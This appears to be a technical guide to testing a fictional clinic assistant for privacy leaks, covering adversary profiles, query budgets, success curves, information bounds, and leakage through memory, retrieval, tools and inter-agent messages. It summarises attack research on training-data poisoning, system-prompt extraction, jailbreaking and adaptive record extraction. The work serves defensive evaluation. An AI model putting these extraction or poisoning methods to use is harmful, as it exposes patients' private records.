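Each bit of information halves the number of remaining possibilities. Suppose that Mrs Adeyemi's review at the invented clinic could fall on any of the next 250 working days. An adversary who ends up ranking the right date first has gained about 8 bits. If he already knew that the review was in March, only about 22 days were possible, and he has gained about 4.5 bits. The assistant disclosed the same date in both cases, but he learned much less from it in the second.

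Whether to give the adversary the system prompt is harder to decide, because nobody can be sure how long the prompt will stay hidden. A cautious designer provides it from the start. Otherwise, the system may score well only because this tester failed to find the prompt.

### Influence over the training data

Some adversaries can add to a model's training data. *Truth Serum* was an early demonstration of how much this can help them. Tramèr and colleagues let the adversary add text once before training, a technique called poisoning, and then only query the finished model. Adding 64 sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to find a six-digit code planted in the training text from 9,018 to 230. Since there are a million possible codes, this raises the exposure from about 6.8 bits to about 12.1.

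The added data works by increasing the target's influence on the model. For membership inference, Tramèr and colleagues explain that the adversary chooses data that makes the model behave as differently as possible with and without the target example. Adding many copies of the example would not help, because the model would then memorise it whether or not it had already been in the training data. In a test on images, added data making up 0.02% of the training set raised the share of true members that the attack identified from 7% to 59%, with the false alarm rate held at 0.1%.

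The effect was largest for examples that had been the safest without poisoning, so a clinic can't assume that only patients with unusual records are at risk. If a vendor fine-tunes its assistant on patients' messages, every patient who writes to the assistant has some influence over its training data, and the adversary profile should include that influence. The 2022 figures come from older models, so the effect in a current product could be larger or smaller.

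### Rating an attack by the effort it takes

Product security has long described attackers by their resources. Common Criteria, an international scheme under which independent evaluators test IT products, uses a points system to rate attack potential, the effort that an attack requires. The scheme's maintenance board, CCMB, publishes the rules in *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The methodology is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 18045, whose current edition appears to be ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (August 2022). The two versions do not differ in content, according to CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025).

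Evaluators add up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, then rising to 17 for six months and 19 for longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
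| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product the attack requires. A total of 0 to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. A product fails if an attack succeeds at or below the level the product is supposed to withstand. For example, if a 21-point attack works, the product resists Moderate attackers but fails an evaluation that requires resistance to High ones.

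In the invented clinic, a proficient attacker using public information and an ordinary laptop might need three weeks to make vendor A's assistant reveal appointments. This attack scores 4 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for a moderate window of opportunity, a total of 11, which is Enhanced-Basic. If he then posts his questions online, a layman can repeat the attack in an evening, and the score falls to 1, for easy access, although the assistant has not changed.

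Several parts of the method transfer well to language models. One factor can make up for another, as when better tools compensate for less skill, and CCMB tells evaluators to rate the combination that demands the least of the attacker. CCMB also warns that several weaknesses may be easier to exploit together than their separate ratings suggest. It treats motivation with caution because, outside the extremes, motivation is difficult to convert into a probability of attack. A clinic may be unable to tell how badly an attacker wants its records, but it can still estimate how much time and skill the attacker might bring.

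The scoring transfers less well. CCMB describes the point values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for a given technology. The knowledge factor covers the product's design, but in a leakage test the adversary's knowledge of the protected data, such as Mrs Adeyemi's name, often matters more. The basic model also leaves out attacks that depend on unlikely chance events. These matter in leakage tests because an assistant that gives varying answers to the same question may leak once in a thousand attempts.

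Another difference is that testers have to measure the effort of attacking a chatbot, whereas CCMB can calculate the effort in its worked example in advance. In that example, a terminal accepts a numeric code of four to six different digits and locks for an hour after six failures. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 5,026 possible codes once obvious sequences are excluded. An attacker who stays below the lockout limit can try 60 codes an hour and will succeed after about 42 hours on average. CCMB gives this attack 1 point, although its description of the access as "easy" should apparently add another. The calculation is possible because each wrong guess eliminates exactly one code, but a refused question eliminates no fixed share of the questions that might work on a chatbot.

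### The strongest adversary or a likely one

Those who want the strongest feasible adversary argue that weak attacks make defences look more robust than they are. Rando and colleagues cite defences for language models whose original evaluations overestimated their robustness. Moreover, if adversary S can do everything that adversary W can do, then S's best attack on any target succeeds at least as often as W's. A low leak rate against S therefore implies a low rate against W, but testing only with W reveals little about how often S would succeed.

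That argument holds for the best possible attacks, but testers can only run the attacks they think of. The argument also requires S to have all of W's permissions, and in many deployments no single adversary is the strongest. For example, the thief with the weights lacks Mr Bell's patient account, so a test against the thief doesn't show what Mr Bell could do.

The opposing view is that a test should use the kind of attacker a deployed system will plausibly face. Otherwise, a clinic choosing between vendors could reject the better product because of an attack that none of its visitors could carry out. This view has support in European data protection law. The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting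 personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators should assess that likelihood by considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation responsible for the data or by another person.

The phrase comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the EDPB lists objective factors for applying it. These include the training data and the model, the setting in which the model is released, the extra information an attacker might have, the cost and time of getting more, and the available technology and its development. A test designer could use most of these factors directly as fields in a profile.

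The EDPB's "reasonably likely" test is strict. The likelihood of exposure must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough if one patient is exposed. Regulators should also consider direct access to the model and unintended disclosure of the model. They may expect different levels of testing for a public model, which unknown people can attack by unknown methods, and for an internal one that only employees can reach. When a model withstands well-known attacks, the EDPB accepts this as evidence of resistance to those attacks only. The opinion covers personal data that a model absorbs in training. It does not settle a clinic's duties to patients whose records the assistant looks up in a database, although the same factors are useful there.

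The realistic approach is weakest where it relies on someone's judgment of which attacks are likely. Vendors have an incentive to assume that attackers will make little effort, and an attack that requires an expert this year may be possible next year for anyone who downloads a free tool.

Rando and colleagues argue that the capabilities of an adversary attacking a language model are hard to specify, and that defences are hard to compare as a result. In earlier research on image classifiers, the standard attacker could change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount, such as 8/255 of its range. The limit was artificial, but everyone could test against it and compare the results. An attacker of a language model can usually enter any text at all. Many studies also let the attacker retrain the model, since the attacker doesn't care whether it remains useful for anything else. Two laboratories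 may therefore each report a test against the strongest attacker but mean very different attackers. Choosing a realistic adversary doesn't remove the difficulty, because that adversary can also enter any text.

In their position paper, Rando and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that the field has become messier because it now studies real security problems instead of toy ones. They are largely concerned with harmful output, which is hard to define. Leakage tests avoid that difficulty because a seeded secret gives testers a clear definition of success, but the adversary still has an unlimited choice of inputs.

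A workable answer is to limit the adversary's resources but leave the methods open. Common Criteria already does this, since CCMB fixes the attack potential that a product must resist but doesn't constrain the method of attack. A leakage test can likewise pair a realistic profile with the best available testers. The clinic still has to judge for itself which positions are realistic and record its reasons. It can also add a stronger profile to see how much margin it has.

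### Three profiles for the clinic assistant

The three invented profiles below assume that neither vendor trains its model on the clinic's records or chats, so they leave out an adversary who holds the model weights. They also leave out the query budget, which the protocol sets separately. The last row adds the Common Criteria points for time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment, in that order, assuming that each adversary uses everything the profile allows. The receptionist rates as Basic even though she starts closest to the clinical notes, because none of the five factors covers what an attacker is already entitled to see.

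| Field (all invented) | Curious patient | Receptionist | Skilled outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant must withhold | Other patients' appointments and notes | Clinical notes | Other patients' appointments and notes |
| Position | Logged in as a patient at the chat window | Logged in to the staff version, with access to the diary | Logged in as a patient, and able to send letters that the assistant reads |
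| Visible signals | Answer text | Answer text and the names of the records the assistant opened | Answer text, reply times and any email the assistant sends him |
| Prior knowledge | The target's name and the format of his own record | All names, appointment dates and the record format | The target's name and birth date, the record format and the system prompt |
| Influence over data | None | Can edit diary entries | Letters only |
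| Adaptivity | Within each target | Within and across targets | Within and across targets |
| Practice | None | A week of ordinary use | A month with a trial copy holding his own invented patients |
| Skill and tools | Layman with a browser | Layman with the clinic's software and staff manual | Expert with scripts and another AI model to draft questions |
| Attack potential | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, Basic | 1 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 4, Basic | 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 17, Moderate |

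## Setting and counting the query budget

The three profiles for the invented clinic still need a query budget. Even with the same limit of 100 queries, two laboratories can run tests of very different strength if they count queries differently.

### What counts as one query

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses "query" to mean generating one whole reply. The attack toolbox in *AdversariaLLM* (2025) counts forward passes, which are single runs of the model's network. A model needs roughly one forward pass for each token it writes, so a 50-token reply is one query by the first definition and about 50 if the second is taken literally.

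| Unit | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Each request to the system | One message can ask about 30 patients |
| Conversation turn | A message and its reply | Later turns build on earlier ones, so ten turns are not ten separate attempts |
| Sampled answer | Each reply the model generates | One request may return several answers |
| Tokens | The amount of text sent and received | One long answer and 20 short ones can use the same number |
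| Money | Fees for the queries | Prices change and differ between vendors |
| Elapsed time | Hours from first query to last | Depends on hardware and rate limits |
| Computing | Arithmetic operations | Outsiders can't measure it on a vendor's servers |

For a chat product, the best main unit is the sampled answer, because each answer is another chance of a leak. In the invented clinic, each message gets one answer, so 100 messages and 100 sampled answers are the same budget. The protocol also caps message length, and a message that asks about 30 patients counts as 30 queries. Testers should also log tokens, fees and hours so readers can convert the result to another unit.

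### Preparation on another copy

Testers should record practice on a trial copy separately from the query budget. The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox makes a similar split, recording forward passes, elapsed time and arithmetic operations once for finding a prompt that works and again for sampling answers with it. A single total could make very different attacks look alike. Best-of-N needs little preparation but samples a great many answers to slightly altered versions of a prompt, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient puts most of its effort into searching for a prompt.

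The clinic can use rate limits and account blocks to slow down queries to its own assistant, but it can't do anything about practice on a trial copy. Suppose, in an invented case, that the skilled outsider sends 20,000 practice messages to his copy and then obtains each of the 300 records with five messages to the clinic's assistant. Dividing the total number of messages by 300 gives about 72 per record, but no record took 72 messages to obtain, and the clinic's logs would show five for each. A second clinic with the same product might also lose each record after five messages, with no new preparation.

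An attack that works on a copy of a model may not work on the hosted product. Some attack programs search for sequences of tokens, but a hosted product accepts only text, and no text produces some of those sequences. In 3,000 runs of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the toolbox's filter caught 2% more of these impossible sequences than earlier filters, and the extra ones affected 94% of the runs. A protocol should therefore count a leak only if the attack works on the tested system, through the access the profile allows.

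Few tools keep records of this kind. *AdversariaLLM* compares four other frameworks. Three track no budget, and the fourth, garak, logs only the elapsed time of a whole run. The AdversariaLLM toolbox is for research on harmful output and so far focuses on models with downloadable weights. A leakage tester can copy its way of recording budgets, but will need another way to count messages and answers on the product.

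### Refusals, retries and blocked accounts

A refused message counts as a query. The wording of the refusal may also help the adversary, as when an assistant declines to discuss "that appointment" and so confirms that there is one. A message that a filter stops before it reaches the model counts too, because the filter is part of the deployment. Each new answer counts as another query, whether the tester regenerates the answer or sends the same message again.

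If a fault in the tester's own equipment, such as a network failure, stops a message from reaching the assistant, the tester should log the failure and resend the message without counting the failed attempt against the budget. A message that a rate limiter rejects doesn't count as a query either, but the wait counts as elapsed time. Testers may reasonably ask a vendor to lift the limit so that the test finishes sooner, if the adversary gets no more queries than the normal limit would have allowed and the report mentions the change.

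When the system blocks an account, the attempt on that target ends, unless the profile allows a second account. Any earlier leak still counts. The tester records when the block came and keeps the target in the results, because a block after 12 messages is a real defence. The tester can't use the remaining 88 messages on another target. Each target needs a fresh account, because otherwise one early block could make the remaining targets look safe when nobody had tested them.

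### Success over repeated attempts

Suppose that one attempt obtains a particular record with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

P(success within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.5%, a tester who tries once will almost certainly see nothing. An adversary who tries 100 times succeeds with probability 39%, and one who tries 1,000 times succeeds with probability 99.3%. Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success, s:

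n ≥ log(1 − s) / log(1 − p)

For s = 95% and p = 0.5%, the answer is 598 attempts.

Hayes and colleagues used this formula to define a measure of memorisation called (n, p)-discoverable extraction. The tester gives a model the start of a passage z from its training text and asks whether n sampled continuations would include the true one at least once with probability p or more. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p_z, the passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable when 1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p. For example, a passage with p_z = 0.5% is (598, 95%)-discoverably extractable but not (100, 95%)-discoverably extractable.

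The older test takes one continuation, usually by always choosing the model's most likely next token, as in the Enron test by Melis and colleagues. Hayes and colleagues show how this can miss a memorised passage. They gave Pythia-12B the first 50 tokens of a passage and looked for the next 50. The correct token was the model's most likely one for the first 36 tokens but only its second most likely for the 37th, so the output differed from the passage from there on. When they instead sampled each token from the 40 most likely, weighted by probability, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50. At that rate, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

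Testers who can see token probabilities can calculate p_z without generating hundreds of answers. They multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token in turn, then put the result into the formula. Hayes and colleagues tested this shortcut on Pythia-6.9B with 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched those from sampling 1,000 continuations per passage. The shortcut works for exact text but not for paraphrases, because there are too many possible wordings to list and add up their probabilities.

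The formula's assumptions may not hold for a chat product. If the assistant stores its replies and returns the same one to the same question, asking 100 times reveals no more than asking once. An adaptive adversary also changes p each time he changes the question, and a good one raises it. Testers have to measure his success rate by running the attack, because no single value of p describes it.

The adversary must also recognise the right answer when he gets it. Hayes and colleagues note that people can check many sensitive items, such as phone and card numbers, using outside sources. An appointment date is harder to check. Suppose the hypothetical assistant had no access to the records and picked a random date from the next 250 working days each time anyone asked. Over 100 answers, it would name Mrs Adeyemi's real date at least once with probability 1 − (249/250)^100, or 33%. A tester who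 counted a record as leaked whenever any of the 100 answers was correct would then report about 100 of the 300 records as leaked, although the assistant had leaked none. Matched controls would reveal the mistake, but it is simpler to make the adversary commit to one final answer per record, unless his profile includes a way of checking.

### Why an average can't be converted

A test report may give only the average leak rate for one attempt, and it is tempting to put that average into the formula. The result is wrong whenever some targets are easier to obtain than others. If p_i is the chance of obtaining target i in one attempt, the share of N targets that leak within n attempts is:

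S(n) = (1/N) × the sum over all targets of [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Very different sets of p_i can have the same average. The three invented systems below all have an average leak rate of 1% per query.

| Queries per record | Every record has a 1% chance per query | One record in ten has a 10% chance per query, the rest none | One record in 100 always leaks, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
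| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10% | 1% |

With 300 records and 100 queries per record, the first system should leak about 190 records and the third should leak three. Putting the average into the formula always gives the first system's result, which is the highest possible for that average. For the third system, that result would be about 63 times too high.

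The protocol should report a success curve, which shows the share of targets that have leaked at each budget. Testers only need to record which query first made each target leak. One run of 1,000 queries per target then also gives the results for smaller budgets, such as the one-shot and best-of-100 rates. With an adaptive adversary, the early part of the curve may be too low, because someone who knows they have only ten messages will probably ask bolder questions than someone with a thousand.

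If the curve flattens well before the last query, more of the same attack would probably gain little. If it is still rising, the final score depends on where the testers happened to stop. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) shows this in side-channel testing, which looks for leaks in physical signals such as a chip's power use. The paper recalculates two leakage statistics at 100 sample sizes, up to 25,000 measurements per group. One statistic was still close to its threshold at 25,000. The other stayed above its threshold only from about 20,000 onward, so testers who stopped at 10,000 would have missed the change.

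Testers should also decide beforehand when they will stop. They can stop querying a target once it has leaked, because the curve uses only the first leak. Ending the whole test when the score looks good, or extending it until something leaks, biases the result. Checking the score repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely when the score is a statistical signal rather than a confirmed secret. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) compares fixed-size tests with "anytime-valid" methods, which control false alarms even if the tester checks after every measurement and stops at any point.

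### Bits leaked per query

An adversary can learn something from a failed answer, for example that Mrs Adeyemi's review is not in March, but counting successes leaves this out. Mutual information includes it, by measuring the average number of bits by which one reply reduces the adversary's uncertainty about the secret. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, and a vague or unreliable one carries less.

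This leads to a minimum number of queries. A secret with K equally likely values contains log₂ K bits. If no reply gives more than I bits on average, then N replies give at most N × I. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, links that total to the adversary's chance of naming the wrong value:

P(error) ≥ 1 − (N × I + 1) / log₂ K

An adversary who wants to be wrong no more than a share ε of the time needs the right-hand side to be at most ε. Rearranging gives:

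N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply this bound to attacks on language models. For a six-digit record number, K is a million and log₂ K is about 19.9. To succeed 95% of the time at 0.1 bit per query, the adversary needs at least (0.95 × 19.9 − 1) / 0.1, or about 180 queries. At one bit per query, the minimum falls to 18.

The bound assumes that all K values are initially equally likely and that I is an upper limit on the information from each reply, whatever the adversary has already learned. Kaneko and Baldwin meet the second condition by assuming that replies are independent and follow the same distribution once the secret is fixed. An adaptive adversary can break that assumption. "Is her review on 14 March?" yields about 0.04 bits when 250 dates are possible, but a full bit when only two equally likely dates remain. A tester who measured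 I on the first question alone would greatly overestimate the number of queries needed.

The result is a minimum, and a real attacker may need many more queries because they don't know which questions are informative. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) reports coming close to the minimum in simulation, recovering an n-bit secret with about n yes-or-no questions, but real assistants answer less reliably.

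Kaneko and Baldwin also state a shorter bound, N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I, which fails for yes-or-no secrets, although they claim it holds for any kind of secret. Suppose Mr Bell wants to know whether Mrs Adeyemi is a patient at the invented clinic, and the assistant always answers truthfully. One answer carries one bit and tells him whether she is, but at ε = 1% the shorter formula requires at least 6.6 queries.

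The formula is also wrong when answers are unreliable. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and each answer is independently correct 75% of the time, an answer carries about 0.19 bits. The formula then gives 36 queries for a 1% error rate, but taking the majority of 19 answers is enough.

The last step of the proof is wrong. Fano's inequality implies that N × I is at least the secret's initial uncertainty minus its remaining uncertainty. Kaneko and Baldwin show that the remaining uncertainty is below log₂(1/ε), which implies that N × I is greater than the initial uncertainty minus log₂(1/ε). They instead conclude that N × I must be at least log₂(1/ε). For a one-bit secret and a small ε, the valid lower bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain N × I.

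For secrets with many possible values, the shorter bound holds under the same assumptions as the longer one, but it is weaker. For the six-digit record number, it gives 44 queries, while the longer bound gives 180. A protocol should use the longer formula for these secrets and neither formula for yes-or-no secrets.

### An experiment on seven models

Kaneko and Baldwin also measured how many queries real attacks take. They used seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 4. They tried to recover hidden system prompts, to get harmful output past the model's safety training (jailbreaking), and to recover articles they had trained the model to forget, given only the titles (relearning). For the system prompts and the articles, success meant a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.8, the same threshold as in the clinic's near-exact grade. They stopped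 each attack after 2,000 queries.

The number of queries needed depended heavily on what the attacker could see. With answer text alone, success took about a thousand queries. Token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and the model's reasoning text reduced it to a few dozen. The size of the drop is uncertain because the results section gives it as roughly a factor of ten with both signals visible, while the conclusion gives it as a factor of ten to a hundred. The conclusion also gives the median for a jailbreak without the extra signals as "thousands of queries", which is hard to reconcile with a cap of 2,000.

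Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the estimated bits per query, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the bits per query halves the number of queries. For adaptive attacks, the slopes for the seven models lay between −0.97 and −1.03. For attacks that only paraphrased a starting prompt, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, as expected, since these attacks did not use the extra signals. They describe all seven adaptive slopes as statistically indistinguishable from −1, but their table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, below the usual 0.05 threshold. The discrepancy is not serious, because 0.039 is the smallest p-value from several separate tasks and the slope itself is −1.03.

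Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to estimate how many bits a reply reveals about whether the attack succeeds. This differs from how many bits it reveals about the hidden text, so their figures should not be used in the Fano bound for a record number. The experiment does support choosing the query budget and the visible signals together, because 100 queries may be generous for an adversary who reads the model's reasoning but far too few for one who sees only answers.

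When Kaneko and Baldwin made the models' answers less random, the estimated leakage fell and the attacks took more queries. A vendor could improve its result by testing at a lower randomness setting than the one customers get, so the protocol should fix that setting before the test.

### Fixed counts in a hardware standard

Side-channel testing, an older field, has already tried setting one budget for everybody. ISO/IEC 17825 is an international standard for testing whether cryptographic modules, the devices that hold and use secret keys, leak through side channels. The tester records many traces, which are measurements of a signal such as power use while the device runs, some with a fixed input and others with random inputs. The device fails if the two groups of traces differ by more than a threshold at any point.

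The first edition, ISO/IEC (2016), set separate limits for its two higher security levels. Whitnall and Oswald's *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* gives these as 10,000 traces for level 3 and 100,000 for level 4, and *Rosita* (2019) reports the same figures. The standard also limited measurement time to 6 hours per test and 72 hours overall for level 3, and to 24 and 288 hours for level 4.

Whitnall and Oswald found even these numbers ambiguous, because the count could apply to each group of traces or to both together, and could cover only the first run or also the repeat run that confirms a result. A count of 10,000 could therefore mean a total of 10,000 traces or 40,000.

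A fixed count also doesn't show how small a leak the test can find. Whitnall and Oswald give the missing link in a formula for the total number of traces:

N = 4 × (z_α/2 + z_β)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, and the two z values come from the accepted rates of false alarms and missed leaks. Saarinen's *WiP* describes a 2021 working draft of the revised standard that took this approach. The draft set d at 0.04 for level 3 and 0.01 for level 4, and the tester used d to calculate the number of traces. With 5% false alarms and 20% missed leaks, for example, the formula gives about 19,600 traces for level 3 and 314,000 for level 4. Correcting for the many points on each trace would increase both numbers.

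The current edition, ISO/IEC (2024), replaced the first in January 2024. According to its introduction, attackers with more resources can still succeed against a device that has passed, and beyond a certain number of traces, further measurements add little assurance.

A chatbot protocol shouldn't copy the trace counts, because a trace is an automated measurement with an input chosen in advance, while a chat adversary can adapt. Saarinen also notes that these pass/fail tests don't really measure how much effort an attack would take, which is what a query budget is for. A designer should still use the draft's method, starting from the smallest leak that matters and working out the number of queries from that.

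### Choosing a budget

The budget should equal the most queries that the adversary in the profile could send before someone stops him or the information loses its value. If the system allows r messages per account per day, and the adversary has a accounts and d days, the budget is:

B = r × a × d

The number of days is the shortest of three periods: the time the profile allows the adversary, the time the operator would need to notice and block the adversary, and the time for which the information is useful. An appointment date loses much of its value once the appointment has passed, while a diagnosis may stay sensitive for life.

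| Invented clinic | Curious patient | Receptionist | Skilled outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed per account per day | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Accounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Query budget per record | 100 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Other actions, counted separately | None | 50 diary edits | 20 letters |
| Preparation, counted separately | None | A week of ordinary use | 20,000 messages to a trial copy |

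The rate limit covers all of the adversary's messages, but the table lists the full limit for each record because an adversary interested only in Mrs Adeyemi can use all 1,000 messages on her. A test that divided them among 300 patients would allow about three for each.

The value of the data can limit the query budget. An attacker who wants to sell records won't spend more on a record than he can get for it. For example, if each message costs him one cent and a record sells for five dollars, he gains nothing by sending more than 500 messages to get it. But an angry relative may not care about the cost, so a designer should cut the budget for this reason only with good evidence about who the attackers are.

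The acceptable chance of a leak should depend on how much the leak would harm the patient. Hayes and colleagues don't recommend the same n and p for every case, because developers may tolerate easy extraction of generic phrases but not of personal details. Suppose the clinic wants the skilled outsider to have less than a 1% chance of obtaining any given record in 1,000 independent attempts. Each attempt must then have less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If the clinic cut the daily limit from 100 messages to 10, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 would be low enough.

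Running the full budget can be expensive. For the skilled outsider, 300 records at 1,000 messages each is 300,000 messages. The testers could instead send 100 messages for every record and continue to 1,000 on 30 records chosen at random before the test starts. This takes at most 57,000 messages and still shows, though less precisely, whether the curve keeps rising after the first 100 messages.

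## Testing prompts, memory, documents and connected tools

Testers need a map of the deployment before they send any messages. Even with a budget of 1,000 messages per record, testers who watch only the chat window will miss a record that the system sends by email.

### Mapping the deployment

The map lists every place that holds information and who can read each one. It has an arrow wherever information can pass from one place to another. A route is a chain of arrows from a protected item to a place the adversary can observe. The third column of the table below gives the arrows for the invented clinic's assistant. The model's context is the text the model processes when it writes a reply.

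| Place (all invented) | What it holds | Where information can go next | Who can read it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | The 300 records | Record search | Clinical staff |
| Record search | Records that match a request | Model's context | Nobody |
| Letters | Post from patients and outsiders | Model's context | Staff |
| System prompt | Clinic rules and internal names | Model's context | Vendor, clinic manager |
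| Conversation memory | Notes from earlier chats | Model's context | Clinic manager |
| Model's context | Whatever the other places supply | Chat, email, diary, memory, log | Nobody |
| Chat | Replies | Nowhere | The logged-in patient |
| Email | Outgoing messages | Nowhere | The recipient |
| Diary | Appointments, with a comment box | Model's context | Receptionists |
| Log | Every step the assistant takes | Nowhere | Vendor's engineers; receptionists see only the names of opened records |

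The shortest route from Mrs Adeyemi's record to Mr Bell goes through the record search, the model's context and his chat. A longer route goes through memory. The assistant may save a note about her appointment during her chat, and if it keeps one memory for all patients, the note may enter the context of Mr Bell's chat the next day.

The design permits a route if no access rule blocks any of its arrows, even if nobody intended information to travel that way. Testers have demonstrated a route if an adversary who fits the profile obtained the target through it within the query budget. They can find permitted routes by reading the configuration and then checking each rule without the model. For example, they can log in as Mr Bell and query the record search directly for Mrs Adeyemi's record. If the search refuses because of who is logged in, every route that relies on it is closed to Mr Bell,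 however he words his requests in the chat. If the only obstacle is an instruction telling the model not to discuss other patients, the design still permits the route, and testers have to attack the whole assistant to find out how often the model lets information through.

| Route from Mrs Adeyemi's record (all invented) | Adversary | Permitted? | Demonstrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, context, chat | Curious patient | Yes, the search ignores who is logged in | Yes, after 41 messages |
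| Search, context, email | Skilled outsider | Yes, the assistant can write to any address | No, after 1,000 messages and 20 letters |
| Search, context, memory, context, chat | Curious patient | No, each patient has a separate memory | No, the rule held when checked directly |
| Search, context, diary | Receptionist | Yes, the assistant can fill in the comment box | Yes, a clinical note appeared during a normal booking |

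Neither the email route nor the memory route leaked, but the email route should worry the clinic more because a more skilled attacker might succeed there. The memory route stays closed as long as the rule works. This comparison assumes the map is right. If a record comes out by a route that isn't on the map, testers should add the missing arrow and look for other routes that use it.

The map also helps testers choose tests. Every permitted route needs at least one test for each profile that can observe its end, and an arrow shared by many routes is worth checking first. Testers can put a different seeded secret in each store so that they can trace a leaked value to its source. If the same date is in the records, the diary and the memory, they can't tell which one leaked it.

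### Memory, retrieved documents and tool calls

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (March 2026) compared routes of this kind in four small research systems. Two of them fetch entries from a memory of 200 records, one to answer questions about health records and the other to act as a web assistant. The third fetches passages from a store of five documents. The fourth uses tools, and it can leak private content either in the inputs the model sends to a tool or when the model repeats a tool's result.

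The attacker had 30 queries, with one retry each, and the researchers repeated every test with five random seeds on each of five models. Those 30 queries covered a whole system, so the attacker had far fewer messages per record than the curious patient in the invented clinic, who has 100. The researchers measured how often a query extracted at least one of the items the system had fetched for it, and how often it extracted all of them. The ranges below cover the five models.

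| Route | At least one fetched item | All fetched items |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 100% | 100% |
| Document search | 80% to 98% | 0% to 21% |
| Tool inputs | 27% to 100% | 26% to 100% |
| Repeated tool results | 37% to 100% | 36% to 100% |

Despite the 100% result for memory, the attacker obtained just over a quarter of the stored records. After 30 queries, it had 55 of the 200 records in one system and 57 in the other. Each query extracted the three or four records that the system had fetched, and the system often fetched the same ones again. Scoring by target would give the lower figure instead of 100%. The results were also identical for all five models and all five seeds, which suggests that they depended largely on how the researchers built these systems.

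Document search leaked often but rarely completely. Three of the models never leaked everything the system had fetched, but they leaked something in 80% of queries. When the researchers had the system fetch four documents per query instead of two, MiniMax-M2.5 leaked something every time, but its rate of complete leaks fell from 21% to about 6%, partly because there was twice as much to recover. Counting only complete leaks would therefore have made the system look safer when it was exposing more documents. The store held only five documents, so the study provides little evidence about searches over thousands of records.

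The researchers tested tools in two ways. In the direct test, a fixed program replaced the model, so the result depended only on whether the channel could carry private content to the attacker. Both tool channels could. In the other test, the model determined what was sent. On tool inputs, DeepSeek leaked in every query and MiniMax-M2.5 in 28% of them. The direct test is evidence of a permitted route, while the test with the model shows how often an attacker can use it. A report needs both results, because the direct result alone would overstate the danger of the MiniMax system, and the 28% alone would not show that changing the model could raise the rate to 100%.

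Some of the results with the model in the loop varied widely between seeds. Qwen3.5-Plus leaked through tool inputs in 31% of queries on average, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across the five seeds. A tester who ran it only once could have found almost anything from no leaks to a serious problem.

The researchers also repeated the tool tests with weak-control prompts, which kept the task but left out the request for private content. Leak rates fell to between 0% and 7%, so the attacker's wording caused nearly all of the leakage in these systems. DeepSeek's rate fell from 100% to zero on both tool channels.

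### Messages between agents

Ordinary use looks much less safe when several agents share the work. A coordinator may read a patient's request and pass part of it to a second agent that deals with insurance, and the messages between them never appear in the chat. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) uses 1,000 scenarios to measure what passes through such channels, a quarter of them in healthcare and the rest in finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gives the agents a task and 29 private fields, of which the task needs about three. Two experts decided which fields were necessary, and the benchmark counts a leak if any other field appears in a channel.

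The software can record seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and saved files. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran the scenarios on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already old by late 2026. They kept 4,979 runs, each covering one task twice, once with a single agent and once with two.

| Channel | Share of runs with a leak |
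|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of the three channels with two agents | 68.9% |

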